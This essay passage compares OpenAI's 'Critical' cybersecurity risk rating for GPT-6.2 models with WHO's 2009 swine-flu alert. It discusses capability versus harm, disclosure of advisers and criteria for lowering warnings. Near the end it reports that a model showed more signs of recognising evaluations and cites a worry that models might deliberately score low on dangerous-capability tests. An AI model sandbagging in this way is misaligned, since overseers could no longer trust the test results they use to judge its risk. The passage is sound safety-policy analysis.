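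Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that neither GPT-6.2 model could attack a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular, and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Whether these results are compatible with "Critical" depends on how OpenAI itself defines "many" and "well-defended". Still, the August warning was largely right about what the model could do.

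### What assessors could do differently

The episode shows why assessors should separate capability from harm. People may take "Critical" for a measure of danger, as they took Phase 6, but the rating describes only what a model can do in tests. The damage also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. The British institute made this distinction when it reported that the Astra models could take over a simulated network, then listed the obstacles a real attacker would still face, such as finding a way in and evading a security team.

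OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI's ability to improve itself, so one model can be rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two. Developers could add an estimate of the likely harm and a confidence rating, as Singapore does for influenza. WHO moved in this direction with its 2013 flu guidance, which WHO expert David Harper called "very much risk-based", according to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013).

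Any developer that changes a risk threshold should publish the old and new wording together, with the date, and show how its existing models would rate under each. Eleven days after the Astra warning, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was open about the revision, unlike WHO when it edited its web page in May 2009. The timing was still awkward, because changing thresholds while a model is close to one lets critics make the kind of charge Wodarg made against WHO. In OpenAI's favour, it judged Astra on 1 September by the definition it had published on 7 August.

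**Risk assessors should name their advisers and disclose those advisers' interests.** WHO's secrecy about its Emergency Committee backfired. OpenAI's August announcement cites "expert assessments" without naming an expert, and its September announcement names none either. Some secrecy may be justified, since people who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks could become targets themselves. Even then, a developer can publish who employs and pays its testers.

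Hong and colleagues were more open. They disclosed that one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers with a representative on their advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before participants began work. Readers who suspect that industry money produced a reassuring result can at least check these safeguards.

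People who assess AI risks should decide in advance what evidence would lower a warning. WHO's pandemic plan included a post-peak stage, but WHO never used it. OpenAI did not state in either of its Astra announcements what finding would move a model back below Critical. For biology, a developer could commit to dropping the label if a laboratory trial showed that its model helped novices by less than a stated amount. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Such a trial would be expensive, but without a rule like this, developers can keep applying a precautionary label to new models indefinitely.

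OpenAI has come closest to a rule of this kind in its proposals for AI that would surpass people. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that limits on such systems "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that they could monitor a system's behaviour. The proposal would loosen the limits when safeguards improve, but it does not cover a danger that turns out smaller than feared, as swine flu did.

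People who assign risk labels should know what those labels trigger. WHO did not pay for the national plans that Phase 6 triggered, whereas OpenAI bears much of the cost of the measures its own labels trigger. Constantin puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The measures also affect users. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and Infobae reports that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

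Outsiders can't always tell what a label requires. A commentary on the 2025 launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that the security standard attached to the High level was too vague for anyone outside OpenAI to check whether the company had met it.

If legislators tied duties to a developer's own risk label, the developer would decide when the law applied and would have a reason to keep the label low. SB 1047 avoided this by using model size as its trigger, which is easy to measure but, like the spread of a virus, is a poor guide to harm.

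### Where the comparison breaks down

In 2009 flu planners had past pandemics to compare with, and within months they had usable death rates. Nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by AI. The decision rule still applies to AI, but its most important term, the chance of a severe outcome, depends much more on judgment. The evidence on AI's cybersecurity risks is closer to what flu planners had than the evidence on its biological risks, because researchers can test cyberattacks safely in weeks and real break-ins leave traces.

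An AI warning may also prompt the precautions that make it look mistaken. This was hardly a problem in 2009, because the vaccine came too late to change the death toll much. But OpenAI put its safeguards on ChatGPT agent before releasing it, so if nobody ever uses the agent to make a weapon, the reason could be that the model was harmless or that the safeguards worked. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing models without their filters. Such a trial measures what a model can help people do, but it can't show how many people would have tried to make a weapon.

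The H1N1 virus also changed little during the pandemic, so a low death rate in September was a reason to relax in December, but AI models change every few months. The result published in February 2026 came from models that their makers had already replaced, so it is a poor reason to lower a warning about GPT-6.2. Newer models may also be harder to test. In a system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. thezvi worries that such a model might deliberately score low on tests of biological skill. If models do this, a reassuring test result would deserve less trust than a reassuring death count.

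The suspected motives also differ. Wodarg accused firms that sold the remedy. An AI developer makes the hazard it warns about, so it might exaggerate the danger to advertise a powerful product or understate it to release the product sooner. It can also hold the product back, which WHO could not do with a virus. OpenAI sells a remedy too, and Fortune (2026) reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The Astra warning delayed the company's most important product, which is evidence that it was not only advertising, just as WHO's six weeks at Phase 5 were evidence against Wodarg's theory. Motive is as hard to settle here as it was in 2009. The findings of Mozilla and the British institute are more useful because they bear on whether the warning was true.

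Some of the sceptics about AI and pandemics know the 2009 episode well. Neil Ferguson, who advised WHO's Emergency Committee, and his Imperial College colleague Wendy Barclay discussed the danger in Pickover's September 2026 article *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*. Barclay called bird flu a high risk "on a numbers game alone", and the Imperial experts thought it highly unlikely that a virus made with AI would cause human extinction. Ferguson said that engineering a dangerous pathogen with AI still takes considerable technical skill, and the group warned that a blanket ban on AI could drive the work underground. Grace and Alexander would answer that a danger can be unlikely and still justify precautions, and that earlier alarms which came to nothing don't show whether the next one will. Ferguson himself expects the technical barriers to fall, and Barclay finds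 reported attempts to misuse AI concerning. The two sides are closer than they sound on light precautions, such as a filter on a chatbot, but further apart on a halt to AI development, which would be a far greater burden and would need much better evidence about the size of the danger.
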